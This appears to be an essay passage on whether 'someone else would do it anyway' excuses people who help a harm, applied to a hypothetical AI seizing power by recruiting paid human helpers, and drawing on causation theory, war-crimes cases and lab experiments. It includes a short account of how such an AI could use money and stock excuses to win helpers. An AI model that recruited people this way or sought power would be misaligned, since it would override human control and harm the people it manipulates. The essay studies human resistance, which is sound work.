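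That apology appeared in 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), which explains why the effect of taking a job is hard to know. The employer may find nobody else at the same salary. The top candidate, who gets the offer, may be much better than the next. The person who would otherwise have got the job is free to work elsewhere. Even if half of a great harm would have happened anyway, the person who takes the job still adds a lot of harm. The article adds that most moral theories that don't judge acts only by their consequences forbid shooting someone a hitman is about to shoot, and criminal courts generally agree.

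*How Substitutable Are Workers?* (Jäger, Heining and Lazarus, 2024) offers some evidence of how easily firms replace people, using German employment records on 34,000 unexpected deaths of workers. On average, the remaining workers' wages rose and they became more likely to stay, especially those in the same occupation as the person who died. A firm that could immediately hire an equally good replacement at the going wage would have had no reason to pay the others more. In an earlier version of the paper, Jäger and Heining reported that replacement costs were larger for specialised skills and in thin markets, where there are few suitable workers or jobs. The firms could advertise openly and take their time, which an AI recruiting in secret during a war could not do.

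### Working at AI companies

Some people who fear that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe consider working for the companies building it, and one argument for doing so is that someone will build it regardless. In *Should you work at a frontier AI company* (2024), 80,000 Hours gives little weight to the claim that, with so many applicants, someone else would do any harmful work anyway. Being offered a job is some evidence that a person will do it better than the next candidate, and the companies' high salaries and fast hiring suggest that they are short of talent. 80,000 Hours advises against most jobs at these companies because the jobs mainly speed up the development of powerful AI. It makes an exception for some roles in safety, security and governance, which may reduce the danger more than they add to it.

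In November 2025, Carlsmith moved from Open Philanthropy, which funds research on AI risks, to Anthropic, where he would help design the character of its Claude models. He published his reasons and the objections he had considered. Critics argue that companies such as Anthropic intensify the race to build dangerous systems, and that people who want to restrain the race should work from outside. They also worry that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who care about safety, and that salaries, shares and colleagues will distort those people's judgement.

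Carlsmith answered that he felt worse about the future when he imagined the industry without Anthropic, because he thought the company unusually likely to do useful things such as sharing evidence of danger and supporting regulation. But he counted its part in speeding up AI as a real harm, which he thought these benefits outweighed. This is more careful than saying that powerful AI will come anyway. Even if rivals are certain to build the same system, so that a is 1 in the formula, a company that brings it forward by six months leaves six fewer months to make it safe, so g is not zero.

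Carlsmith defended his own move by saying that he was especially well suited to the work, not that he was replaceable. He thought the work could be worth doing even if the company as a whole did harm. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini similarly wrote in *Career update* that he joined Anthropic in 2025 because he believed he could have "maximum impact in the near-term" at a company that trains large models.

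A person can consistently claim to be replaceable in one part of a job but not in another. An engineer might be no better than the next applicant at making models more powerful, but much more likely to report a danger. By taking the job, she would then add little harm and some benefit. The shortage of talent weakens her claim to be replaceable, because a company that cannot find enough engineers has no ready substitute for her ordinary work. The defector can claim only that he is replaceable, since he offers no benefit that his replacement would not.

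### Many candidates, rare skills and short deadlines

The replacement argument is strongest when the task is easy and many people are willing to do it. If an AI needs someone to rent a server, and thousands of people would do it within the hour for the same fee, one person's refusal changes almost nothing. The same is true if the AI can do the job itself.

It is much weaker when few people can do the job or most of them would refuse. If there are n other candidates and each independently refuses with probability q, the chance that nobody steps in is qⁿ:

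| Other candidates | Each refuses with probability 50% | Each refuses with probability 90% | Each refuses with probability 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 99% |
| 3 | 13% | 73% | 97% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 35% | 90% |
| 100 | almost zero | 0.003% | 37% |

With a hundred candidates, the AI will almost certainly find a helper even if nine in ten refuse. But if it needs someone within an hour and takes 20 minutes to approach, persuade and check each person, it can try only three, and the chance that nobody helps rises from 0.003% to 73%. Needing a rare skill also reduces the number of candidates. A data centre may employ a hundred people, but if only one other person can restart its cooling system, the first row of the table applies.

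Candidates often have the same reasons for refusing, such as loyalty to the same town or fear of the same punishment, so they are more likely to all refuse than the table suggests. If all the guards at the gate would refuse, any one of them could change the outcome by helping the AI. But candidates may also share the excuse that someone else would help anyway. If every guard would open the gate because the others would, each is right that refusing alone achieves nothing, and experiments suggest that this belief does make people more willing to cause harm.

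A guard who doesn't know which of these groups she is in cannot tell whether she is replaceable. She may be able to find out by talking to the others, and the conversation could also change the answer. If she persuades eight of the other nine to refuse, and the ninth has a 50% chance of opening the gate, her own refusal gives the humans a 50% chance of keeping it shut.

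## Responsibility for an outcome one did not decide

A guard who opens a gate for the AI may be right that a colleague would have opened it a moment later. A technician may be right that the AI had more halls than it needed. Both can then truthfully say they changed nothing, but they may still have done wrong. Courts have often convicted people whose help made no provable difference. Philosophers disagree about why such people might be to blame, and under some of their answers the excuse could still hold when the outcome really is settled.

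### Causes that the outcome did not need

Lawyers usually begin by asking whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes this but-for test as by far the dominant explicit test in Anglo-American criminal law and tort, the law of civil wrongs. The test fails under overdetermination, when people contribute more than the outcome needs. Suppose two people separately light fires, either of which could destroy a house, and the fires join and burn it down. Each person can say that the other fire would have been enough, so by the but-for test neither fire caused the damage. Judges have found this conclusion absurd.

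The same thing happens if the AI needs 4,000 halls and 6,001 stay connected, including the technician's. Each of the 6,001 helpers can correctly say that the AI would have won without her help. If the but-for test settled who was to blame, an AI could free all its helpers from blame by recruiting one more than it needed.

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré laid the basis for a different test in 1959, and the legal scholar Richard Wright later developed it and gave it the name NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". It works like this:

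1. List the conditions that actually held.
2. Choose a group of them that was enough to produce the outcome.
3. Take away the contribution in question. If the rest of the group would not have been enough, the contribution was a cause.

Corey Katz gives an example in *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy* (Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy, 2023). A measure needs three votes and gets four, from A, B, C and D. The votes of A, B and C were enough to pass it, but those of B and C alone would not have been. So A's vote was a cause, even though the measure would have passed without it. Likewise, the technician's hall belongs to many groups of exactly 4,000 halls, each of which would be one short without hers.

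The test also covers contributions that are much too small to do harm alone. In the New York case *Warren v. Parkhurst* (1904), 26 mill owners each let a trivial amount of sewage into a creek, and the combined stench made a property downstream useless. The court concluded that the owners had caused the injury together, although none of them had caused it alone.

Whether something is a cause also depends on timing. If one fire destroys the house before the other arrives, only the first is a cause, because the second had no house left to burn. The guard who opens the gate is therefore a cause of what follows, while the colleague who stood ready to replace her is not. Similarly, a hall that the AI had not begun to use by the time it won was not a cause of its victory.

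Courts do not always reach the same results as the NESS test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that when several people fail to act, and any one failure would have been enough to cause the harm, courts mostly hold none of them liable for it, even if each had a legal duty to act. Suppose the AI will win if either of two halls stays connected, and both technicians ignore the government's order to disconnect them. Each technician has only failed to act, so this rule might protect both from liability for the AI's victory. It would not protect someone who rented the AI a server, because renting is an act, and it would not protect the technicians from a charge of disobeying the order.

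### Degrees of responsibility and blame

Under the NESS test, a vote in a landslide is as much a cause as a vote that decides the election. The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed a way to tell them apart. They set a person's degree of responsibility at

1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of changes that would make the outcome depend on what that person did. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, works through two elections. If a candidate wins by 6–5, each of the six winning votes is already decisive, so k is 0 and each of those voters has a responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins by 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides before any one vote became decisive, so k is 5 and the responsibility of each is 1/6. For the technician whose hall is one of 6,001 when the AI needs 4,000, k is 2,001 and her responsibility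 is 1/2,002.

These degrees of responsibility are not shares of the outcome. In the 6–5 election they add up to 6, whereas Shapley values, which divide a group's result among its members, always add up to the whole. A person's degree of responsibility also falls as the number of helpers grows. A defector who persuaded 1,000 colleagues to join her could have a lower degree of responsibility for the AI's victory than if she had defected alone, though she would have behaved much worse.

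Chockler and Halpern separately define a person's degree of blame as the responsibility she should have expected to bear, given what she knew. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one rifle has live bullets, but nobody knows which. The man with the live bullets has a responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have none, yet each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. Now suppose the technician thinks it equally likely that 3,999 or 4,999 other halls will stay connected. If the AI wins, her responsibility will be 1 in the first case and 1/1,001 in the second, so her degree of blame is just over one half. It stays the same even if she later learns that the AI had a thousand halls to spare.

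Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave people's intentions and alternatives out of their definitions, though they accept that moral judgements need both. A technician who acted for money could have the same score as one who acted to save her child.

### Partial causes and joint projects

The philosopher Alvin Goldman argued in *Why Citizens Should Vote* (1999) that every vote for the winner helps to cause the victory, however large the majority, and that every vote against the winner works against it. He held that people are responsible for what they help to cause, so citizens earn credit for supporting good candidates and blame for supporting bad ones. The historian of political thought Richard Tuck adopted much of this argument in *Free Riding* (2008), adding that a person can reasonably want to belong to the group whose contributions actually bring about a result. *Are Citizens Causally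 Responsible for Voting Outcomes* (Nick 2021) combines Wright's test with Parfit's work to argue that individual voters can be causally responsible as members of a set.

If Goldman is right, the technician is to blame for the AI's victory as soon as her hall helps produce it. The blog post *Valuing Unnecessary Causal Contributions* (2015) accepts that surplus votes are partial causes but questions why that should matter morally. Suppose a hundred firefighters are about to put out a fire. Someone who drives across the country to throw on one more bucket of water becomes a partial cause of a good result, but she would have done better to stay home.

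This objection seems weaker when the result is bad. Katz imagines 10,000 strangers who each throw a rock at a man. All the rocks hit him at once, and ten would have been enough to kill him. Katz is reluctant to say that nobody caused the death or that nobody acted wrongly. The case is less clear if the throwers knew beforehand that the man would die the same way whatever any one of them did. Many people would still condemn them, but perhaps for being willing to throw a rock at someone rather than for a contribution that wasn't needed to kill him.

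The philosopher Christopher Kutz bases responsibility on what people intend. On his account, people act jointly if they have roughly the same goal in mind and each intends to do a part in achieving it. Each is then an "inclusive author" of the result and can say "we did it". One of his examples is the bombing of Dresden in the Second World War. An additional airman may have made no difference to the destruction, but he shared responsibility for it because he took part, even if he opposed the raid and flew only to avoid a dishonourable discharge. The account therefore covers a defector who hopes the humans will win, as long as she intends to do her part in the AI's campaign.

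Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, doubts that this kind of authorship makes an act wrong. In another of Kutz's examples, two friends are having a picnic, and one ruins a flower bed by laying the blanket on it while the other fetches the drinks. The second friend may owe the gardener an apology, but she did nothing wrong. The technician, unlike the second friend, can foresee the harm. But if she also knows that taking part will not add to it, Kutz still has to explain why she should refuse.

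Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, turns this into a dilemma. If doing one's part means helping the project, a useless contribution does not count. If it means only expressing support, a person could do it just as well by holding up a banner, and the theory no longer explains what is wrong with this particular contribution. The AI asked the technician for the hall, and she supplied it in return for a promise of payment. That is ordinarily enough to count as doing a part in someone's plan, even if she says that her surplus hall only expressed support.

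### Degrees of complicity

Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin's account of complicity in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) does not require a shared project. As Katz explains their view, a person is complicit if she voluntarily contributes to someone else's wrongdoing and knows, or should know, that she is doing so. The contribution need not be necessary, but it must be "potentially essential", meaning that it would have made the difference in some course of events not too far from the actual one. One rock among 10,000 meets this condition because most of the others might have missed. The technician's hall meets it if thousands of her colleagues might realistically have refused.

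An act that could never have helped falls outside the definition of complicity. Katz considers a Nazi who posts propaganda that everyone ignores, including the other Nazis. He calls this attempted complicity. The act may be wrong, but not because of anything it contributes. A technician who offers the AI a hall full of broken machines would be in the same position.

Lepora and Goodin argue that complicity comes in degrees. It is worse if the main wrong is worse, if the helper acts more freely, knows more or contributes more, or if she shares the wrongdoer's purpose. By most of these measures the defector's complicity is serious, since she freely and knowingly helps with a very great wrong. It is less serious in that she contributes little and may not want the AI to win.

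Katz thinks the small size of each contribution is a serious problem for this approach. In his example, a retailer sells dresses made by child slaves to a million customers a year and would stop only if it had fewer than 10,000 customers. Each customer is complicit, but to such a small degree that it is hard to say why she should care. He suggests that her reason may have to come from considerations other than the outcome, and he does not think these show that buying from such companies is usually wrong, all things considered. The same problem arises for one hall among 6,001, although an AI's seizure of power is a much greater wrong than the retailer's.

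### Helping while the outcome is open

Nefsky proposes that people can help without making a difference. In her usual example, which comes from Parfit, 10,000 men in a desert are suffering from intensely painful thirst, and 10,000 people nearby each have a pint of water to pour into a shared cart. One pint gives each man only an extra drop, too little to notice, but together the donors can end the men's suffering.

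Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, sets out two conditions that must hold when a person acts if the act is to be capable of helping:

- The outcome might fail to happen, at least partly because too few people act in this way.
- The outcome might happen, at least partly because enough people do.

Asker illustrates the first condition with passengers who bail out a leaking ship, unaware that infallible pumps will start just before it is too late. If the passengers save the ship, each bucketful is part of the cause, but none of the passengers has helped, because the pumps would have saved the ship anyway.

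The technician can therefore use her excuse for the AI's victory only if her hall does not help it win. If the AI could still lose because too few halls stay connected, her hall can help it, even if the outcome turns out not to depend on hers. Her hall does not help it win if the AI has already destroyed the last means of resistance, or if the war depends only on a hidden flaw in the AI's weapons. Even then, the excuse does not cover any extra deaths her hall might cause.

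Asker argues that Nefsky's account fails by the standards Nefsky applied to other theories. Nefsky objected that reasoning from expected effects, such as Kagan's argument from triggers, sometimes gives people only a very weak reason to act, or none. According to Asker, Nefsky's own account does not reliably give people a weighty reason in the relevant cases either. Its two conditions require only that both outcomes be possible, and a mere possibility does not show how much a person should give up to help.

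In *The Psychological Basis of Collective Action*, Fanciullo describes a case that further challenges the account. A single machine will release either 9,999 pints into the cart or none, and one person stands beside it with the last pint. The chance that the men will get enough water is the same as before, yet adding the pint now seems pointless. A technician with one spare computer might be in this position if the war depended on whether a single enormous data centre stayed connected. The outcome would be uncertain and would depend on computing power, but her computer would still be irrelevant.

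### Being ready to refuse

Some people know for certain that they cannot improve the result, and only because of one another. Pinkert (2015), in *What If I Cannot Make a Difference (and Know It)*, imagines Ann and Ben, who own factories on opposite banks of a river. Each factory employs 100 people, and 100 more live by fishing downstream. Waste from one factory is enough to kill all the fish. A factory that produces cleanly while its rival pollutes will go out of business. The number of livelihoods that survive is therefore:

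| | Ben pollutes | Ben produces cleanly |
|---|---|---|
| Ann pollutes | 200 | 100 |
| Ann produces cleanly | 100 | 300 |

Ann and Ben would each pollute whatever the other did, and both know it. If Ann alone produced cleanly, she would destroy 100 livelihoods and save no fish, and the same is true of Ben. Both are right to pollute if judged by the consequences of their own acts, although together they deprive 100 people of their living.

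Pinkert agrees that Ann should pollute, but he objects that she would pollute even if Ben did not. He thinks people should do what is best in the actual situation and also be disposed to do what would be best if others acted differently. He applies this to arms dealers who supply a rich warlord. The warlord will buy the same number of weapons at almost any price, so each dealer knows that another will make the sale if he refuses. No single dealer affects how many weapons the warlord gets, but a dealer who would sell even if all the others stopped has a bad character.

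A defector can likewise ask herself whether she would turn down the reward if she learned that her colleague had refused, so that her own refusal would matter. If she would, Pinkert finds no fault with her, and the excuse works. If she would still take the money, it may be true that she changed nothing, but that was not why she accepted.

Pinkert admits that his rule needs adjusting when people choose at the same moment, because no one can respond to what the others actually do. *The Difference We Make* (Forcehimes and Semrau 2015) raises two further problems. First, the demands on a person's actions can conflict with the demands on their character. Suppose a man is about to kill 20 children and will release 19 if a passer-by kills one. Killing the child produces the best result but may harden the passer-by so much that he would act wrongly in many other situations.

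They also think Pinkert leaves out how Ann and Ben became so stubborn. Ann's stubbornness would be harmless only if Ben were stubborn first, and Ben would need the same excuse from Ann. So unless one of them had a good reason, somebody made an earlier choice that we can already condemn by ordinary reasoning about consequences. Two technicians who each accept because the other is sure to accept should likewise ask how that became certain. If one of them announced early on that she would take the money, the announcement may have done the harm.

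### Aid that a crime did not need

Courts have faced this excuse in murder cases. In the Alabama Supreme Court's *State v. Tally* (1894), the accused was a judge, John Tally. His brothers-in-law, the Skeltons, had ridden out with guns after a man named Ross. One of Ross's relatives telegraphed the next town to warn him. Tally then wired the telegraph operator there, telling him to say nothing and not to let Ross get away. The operator did not deliver the warning in time, and the Skeltons killed Ross.

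Nobody could show that Ross would have escaped if he had received the warning, but the court held that this did not matter. It was enough that Tally's help made the killing easier, even if the killers would very probably have succeeded without it, or that it deprived Ross of "a single chance of life". The court removed Tally from office. Its reasoning fits a technician who slightly raises the AI's chance of winning, because the human side loses a chance even if nobody can later prove that it would have used it.

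The court did not have to rule on help that was useless from the start, but the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a model for state laws, covers it. Under the Code, a person who tries to aid a crime with the purpose of promoting it is an accomplice, even if the attempt achieves nothing. A defector could argue that she wanted only the money and had no such purpose.

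Several leaders of the *Einsatzgruppen*, the mobile units that murdered more than a million people, most of them Jews, used the argument from replacement at their trial in Nuremberg (1947–48). They said that evading their orders would have been useless because their successors would have carried them out. The American judges replied that no defendant could know what his successor would have done, and that each was on trial for his own guilt. The first reply disputes the facts, so it would fail against a defendant whose successor was certain to obey, but the second would still apply to him.

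International tribunals have since held that a helper's contribution must be substantial, but that the crime need not have depended on it. In *Furundžija* (1998), the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that a person aids a crime if he knowingly gives practical help, encouragement or moral support that has a substantial effect on it. For members of a joint criminal enterprise, who share the intention to commit the crime, the same tribunal later required only a "significant" contribution, a lower standard. A defector who did not share the AI's aims would be judged by the higher standard, and her lawyer could argue that one hall among 6,001 had no substantial effect. The size of a contribution can therefore sometimes decide whether a person is guilty at all.

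German courts have gone further with people who worked in Nazi camps. In 1969 the Federal Court of Justice rejected the idea that everyone who had served at Auschwitz was responsible for all the murders there, and for decades prosecutors usually looked for proof that a suspect had helped with particular killings. But in 2011 a Munich court convicted John Demjanjuk, a former guard at the Sobibor death camp, as an accessory to about 28,000 murders without linking him to any individual death. The camp existed only to kill people, and the court held that his work as a guard had helped it do so. He died while his appeal was pending.

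The Federal Court of Justice approved similar reasoning in 2016, when it upheld the conviction of Oskar Gröning, who had counted the money taken from prisoners at Auschwitz. In August 2024 it upheld the conviction of Irmgard Furchner, a typist for the commandant of the Stutthof camp, as an accessory to more than 10,000 murders. Under German law, an accessory's help must further or ease the crime, but the crime need not depend on it, so Furchner could be convicted even though the camp could presumably have found another typist.

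These cases are closer to the defector's than elections are, because the accused knowingly worked for an organisation that was killing people. One important difference is that the camp staff each served for months or years, whereas the defector might help for only one night.

### Guilt and the size of the sentence

The size of a person's contribution often matters more in sentencing than in deciding guilt. Under the German criminal code, murder carries a life sentence, but judges must reduce the penalty for an accessory, normally to between three and fifteen years. Demjanjuk received five years and Gröning four. Furchner was sentenced under juvenile law because she was 18 or 19 when she worked at the camp, and she received a suspended sentence of two years. In the United States, federal sentencing guidelines recommend a lower penalty for people who played a minor or minimal part in a crime.

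In tort law, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each of several people who together cause a harm can be liable for all of it. But when courts divide the cost among them, they may consider how strongly each person's act contributed and how much each was at fault.

Judges have also considered whether a replacement would have done the same thing, particularly when the accused acted under a threat. Dražen Erdemović, a soldier in the Bosnian Serb army, admitted taking part in the massacre of hundreds of unarmed men near Srebrenica in 1995. He said his superiors told him, when he objected, to shoot or stand with the victims. The men would have died whatever he did. In 1997 the appeals judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia ruled by three to two that duress could not fully excuse a soldier for killing innocent people, though it could reduce his sentence. Antonio Cassese,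 one of the two dissenters, thought duress might excuse him if the victims would certainly have died anyway. Erdemović later pleaded guilty to a war crime instead of a crime against humanity, and the tribunal reduced his sentence from ten years to five.

Even Cassese's argument would not help the defector, because she would lose only a reward by refusing, whereas Erdemović would have lost his life. Payment is not a reason for a lighter sentence, and it often makes a crime more serious. Many legal systems, for example, punish killing for money more severely than other killings.

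## Experiments on people who think their choice changes nothing

The excuse may change what people do, whether or not it is sound. In laboratory experiments, people are more willing to take money for causing harm when they expect the harm to happen anyway. The effect ranges from a few percentage points to a near-total loss of restraint. Its size seems to depend largely on how many other people could cause the same harm, and on whether participants have watched them do it. Voters, by contrast, barely respond when researchers tell them that an election is close. All of these studies used small stakes, and none involved betraying one's own side.

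### Ten euros for a mouse

Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, offered students in Bonn €10 each to agree to the killing of a healthy young mouse. The students first watched a video of mice dying in a cage as it filled with gas. Of the 124 students who each decided alone about one mouse, 46.0% took the money. (The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would have died without the experiment, but the students learned this only afterwards.)

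Another 128 students decided in groups of eight, and each group had eight mice. Every member who accepted got €10, but a single acceptance killed all eight mice. The members chose at the same time, without knowing what the others would do. In this version 58.6% took the money. The difference of about 13 percentage points is narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.04). It may understate the effect of feeling unimportant, because a student whose choice was pivotal in a group decided whether eight mice lived, instead of one.

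Every mouse in all 16 groups died, compared with 46% of the mice whose fate one student decided. Most of this difference comes from the rule that a group's mice lived only if all eight members refused. If the students in groups had accepted no more often than those who decided alone, all eight would have refused only about 0.7% of the time (0.54 to the power of eight).

After choosing, the students in groups estimated the chance that all seven others had refused, which is the chance that their own choice made a difference. Those who gave higher estimates were much less likely to have taken the money. Among those certain that their choice made no difference, 17.9% had refused.

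Falk and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model. Let c be how bad a student finds the death of the mice, measured in units of €10, and let p be the chance that she is pivotal. If she accepts, she gets the money and the mice certainly die, which is worth 1 − c. If she refuses, the mice die unless she is pivotal, which is worth −(1 − p)c. She therefore accepts if

pc ≤ 1

The technician makes the same comparison when she weighs the AI's reward against her expected effect on the war. Someone who would refuse €10 if that were certain to save the mice may accept it when refusing would probably save none.

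Falk and colleagues fitted the model to the students' choices and beliefs, and estimated that 13.6% would refuse whatever they believed about the others. The rest varied widely in how much they cared, and on average, avoiding the killing of eight mice was worth about €71 to them. On these estimates, only 9% of students would have killed eight mice for €10 if the decision had been theirs alone. The method assumes that how much a student cares about mice is unrelated to what she expects of others. That may be wrong, since people who care little could easily suppose that others care little too.

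### How refusal unravels

The model also predicts what would happen if the students could work out how everyone else was reasoning. Suppose that all eight members of a group begin by choosing as if each were deciding alone, so that 9% accept. The chance that any seven of them all refuse is then only 52%. A student who realises this will accept if the mice's lives are worth less than about €19 to her, and no longer only if they are worth less than €10. That brings in more people, which lowers the chance of being pivotal again. With the estimates from the experiment, the process takes only a few steps:

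| Share who accept | Chance that the other seven all refuse | A student who knows this accepts if the mice are worth less to her than |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 52% | €19 |
| 22% | 17% | €58 |
| 55% | 0.4% | over €2,500 |
| 86% | less than 1 in a million | over €10 million |

In the end, almost everyone who still refuses would refuse whether or not their choice changed anything. Nobody has become more callous, and nearly everyone who accepts would have spared the mice if the choice had been theirs alone.

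In smaller groups, most people might still refuse. Falk and colleagues calculated that if three people decided about the same eight mice, there would be three possible equilibria, with 14.0%, 65.6% or 85.5% of people accepting. Most people would refuse if they all expected the others to refuse, and accept if they all expected the others to accept. The middle equilibrium is a tipping point like the one in Apolte's model of defection from a dictator. So two equally decent teams of technicians could behave very differently because of what their members believe about one another.

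Some students in the real groups of eight still refused, apparently because they overestimated their chance of being pivotal. Given how often people refused, the true chance was about 0.2%, yet a quarter of the students put it above 35%. This does not look like self-deception, because students who wanted an excuse would have underestimated the chance. In a later experiment, Falk and colleagues paid 87 outsiders to make accurate predictions, and they were about as far off as the participants.

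So some of the restraint in these groups was based on a mistake, and accurate information might end it. But if a technician's hall matters more than she thinks, telling her the truth would give her a stronger reason to refuse.

### Learning what others have done

The later experiment replaced the mice with a charity for children with cancer. Each participant could keep €10 or have €15 donated to the charity. When people decided alone, 39.7% kept the money. In groups of eight, one selfish choice cancelled the whole group's €120 donation. In these groups, 58.3% of people kept the money, and no group donated anything.

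Participants then learned whether their group's donation had survived and were unexpectedly asked to choose again. The share of selfish choices in the groups rose by another 12.5 percentage points. Among people who decided alone, it rose by less than one point, so repetition by itself changed little. The rise in the groups seems to have come from the news that other members had already destroyed the donation. Participants whose estimate of their own importance fell the most were also the most likely to switch to the selfish option.

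In a third version, the eight members chose one after another and could see all the earlier choices. Once somebody had destroyed the donation, 145 of the 153 people who followed took the money. The excuse was true for them, since refusing would have cost them €10 and helped nobody. The other eight, about 5%, refused anyway, which suggests that few people in this setting would decline a reward purely to avoid taking part in the harm.

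By contrast, only 43.3% of the people who chose first took the money, close to the share among those who decided alone. But of the 17 first movers who declined it, only two saw the donation survive all seven later choices. In the second round, the share of first movers who took the money rose to 76.7%. A technician who hears that her colleagues have already sided with the AI is in the position of the later movers, if the threshold has in fact been passed. One who only expects them to do so is closer to a first mover, and her refusal may preserve others' reason to refuse.

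### Conflicting results on replacement

In the group experiments, one person's selfish choice was enough to cause all the harm. Studies of the excuse that someone else would do it anyway have produced more mixed results.

Bartling and Özdemir (2023), in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, tested whether people act more selfishly when someone else could take the selfish option in their place. A 2017 version of the paper concluded that participants used this possibility as an excuse when there was no social norm against the selfish act, but not when there was one. The published version concludes only that the data are consistent with the possibility that a clear norm limits the use of the excuse. If that is right, the excuse should have little influence on people tempted to betray their own side, because most people strongly condemn such betrayal.

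Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, came to a much gloomier result. They put students in Amsterdam into markets with five buyers and five sellers. Every trade gave the two traders a profit to share but cancelled a €1.50 donation to UNICEF for measles vaccine. The first trades were worth more than the donation, but profits shrank as trading went on, until a buyer and a seller had only 20 cents to split between them. The markets differed in how much each person could trade:

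| Limit for each trader | Share of possible trades made | Traders who tried to make the 20-cent trades |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit out of 5 | 75.5% | 16% |
| 3 units out of 15 | 78.3% | 32% |
| 15 units out of 15 | 99% | 83% |

In the first two markets, a trader who held back reduced the total number of trades, because the other traders had limits too. In the third, anybody could take over any trade, so one person holding back made no difference unless nearly everyone else did the same. When the people from this market decided individually, only 9% were willing to cancel a first donation for 20 cents.

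Participants shared a norm against the trades. After trading, those in all three markets rated cancelling a donation for €1 as, on average, "somewhat socially inappropriate" at best. One participant wrote afterwards that "my faith in humanity has taken a giant blow". The ratings were no more lenient in the unrestricted market than in the other two, so people there continued to disapprove of what they were doing.

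A few unscrupulous traders could in principle have made all the harmful trades. To test this, Ziegler and colleagues formed groups only from people who cared a moderate amount about the donations, and told the members this. These groups still made 99.8% of the possible trades.

Two further treatments provide the best evidence that beliefs about replacement cause the behaviour. Just before a late and barely profitable trade, some participants saw figures from an earlier session in which many people had tried to trade at that point, and others saw figures from a session in which nobody had. Among those who had to make the first offers, 70% of the participants who saw many attempts tried to trade, compared with 44% of those who saw none. The researchers chose at random who saw which figures, so the difference cannot simply reflect selfish people's tendency to think that others are selfish.

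### Why the results might differ

In an influential experiment published by Falk and Szech in 2013, people were more willing to let a mouse die when they bargained in a market than when they decided individually. Repetition may explain the difference, because people made the individual decision once but bargained for ten rounds. In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (2020), Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir varied market interaction and repetition separately, using a donation for leprosy surgery in India, and concluded that repetition had caused the decline in moral behavior.

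This cannot fully explain the results in Amsterdam, where all three markets ran for the same number of periods. But people in the unrestricted market had many more opportunities to act within each period, and they could watch others take the trades they had turned down. They each made about eight offers or acceptances at or before the least profitable stage, compared with fewer than 1.4 for traders in the restricted markets.

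The strength of the norm may matter too. Participants in Ziegler and colleagues' study thought it somewhat less inappropriate to cancel a donation in a market than in an individual decision. In the leprosy experiment, 61 of 62 people asked about the norm expected others to condemn taking the money, and most of those 61 expected the strongest condemnation available. The norm was much clearer in the leprosy experiment, but that experiment did not test the replacement excuse.

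The most plausible reading is that a norm restrains people while they can still hope that others will follow it, and restrains them much less once they have seen others break it. Nobody has tested this directly by varying both the norm and what people see others do in the same experiment. If this is correct, a strong taboo on helping the AI could hold for a long time and then fail quickly after a few well-publicised defections.

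### When the excuse is only a sentence

An excuse can also influence people when the situation it describes stays the same. For *Excuse My Behavior*, a preliminary draft, Danzer and Holzmann (2025) surveyed 2,414 people chosen to resemble Germany's adult population. Participants chose between an ordinary cotton shirt and an organic one, between apples from New Zealand and apples from Germany, and between a flight and a train from Munich to Paris. The first option in each pair was cheaper but caused more carbon emissions.

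Some participants also read an excuse. For the flight, one group read that someone else might take the seat, and another read that the seat might stay empty, so refusing would be a waste. A third group read only neutral information, such as that tickets were still available, and a control group read nothing extra.

*Consumption Choices and Policy Preferences under Social Interdependence* (Holzmann, 2026) reports the later analysis. Compared with the control group, the replacement excuse raised the share choosing the flight by 6.7 percentage points and the ordinary shirt by 7.2 points, but had no clear effect on the choice of apples. Neither increase was significantly larger than the one among people who read the neutral information. The waste excuse had a stronger effect, 8 to 12 points on all three choices, which was still detectable for the apples and the flight one to two weeks later.

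These results are weaker than those from the unrestricted market, which is unsurprising because participants only read a sentence saying that someone else might step in and never saw anyone do so. It is surprising that the sentence had any effect, because the excuses were about a seat on an imaginary flight, while the choices could have real consequences. For a fifth of the participants, the researchers carried out one choice, either paying them the difference in price or funding a real cut in emissions. That cut depended entirely on the participant's own choice, and no other traveller could replace it.

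An AI looking for helpers could offer such excuses as well as money. It might tell the technician that her hall will stand idle if she disconnects it, or that the reward will go to a colleague. Either statement could make her more willing to accept, even if it were irrelevant to what her help would do.

In a second experiment by Holzmann, participants could actually be replaced. Each could buy up to two products, and each product earned the buyer €2 but cancelled a payment to offset 25 kg of carbon dioxide. Some participants were the only buyer in their market, while others were followed by a second buyer who could buy whatever they left. First buyers bought no more on average than people who were alone, so the prospect of being replaced did not appear to weaken their restraint. But second buyers undid some of that restraint by buying what was left, which raised total purchases by 0.68 products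 per market. Participants also thought it less acceptable to buy both products when someone else was waiting, so first buyers may have held back to be fair to the second buyer.

### Voters and protesters

Voting experiments test the same belief, with staying at home as the selfish choice. In 2007 David Levine and Thomas Palfrey published a laboratory test of the theory of turnout, using electorates of 3 to 51 people who each faced a random cost of voting. As the theory predicts, turnout fell as electorates grew and was higher when the two sides were close in size. Supporters of the smaller side were also more likely to vote than supporters of the larger one, which is called the underdog effect. In the larger electorates, people voted more often than purely selfish people would have.

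The underdog effect suggests that people work harder for a side that is behind. But Levine and Palfrey's participants could not defect to the larger side for a reward, so the effect may not hold for the human side of a struggle with an AI.

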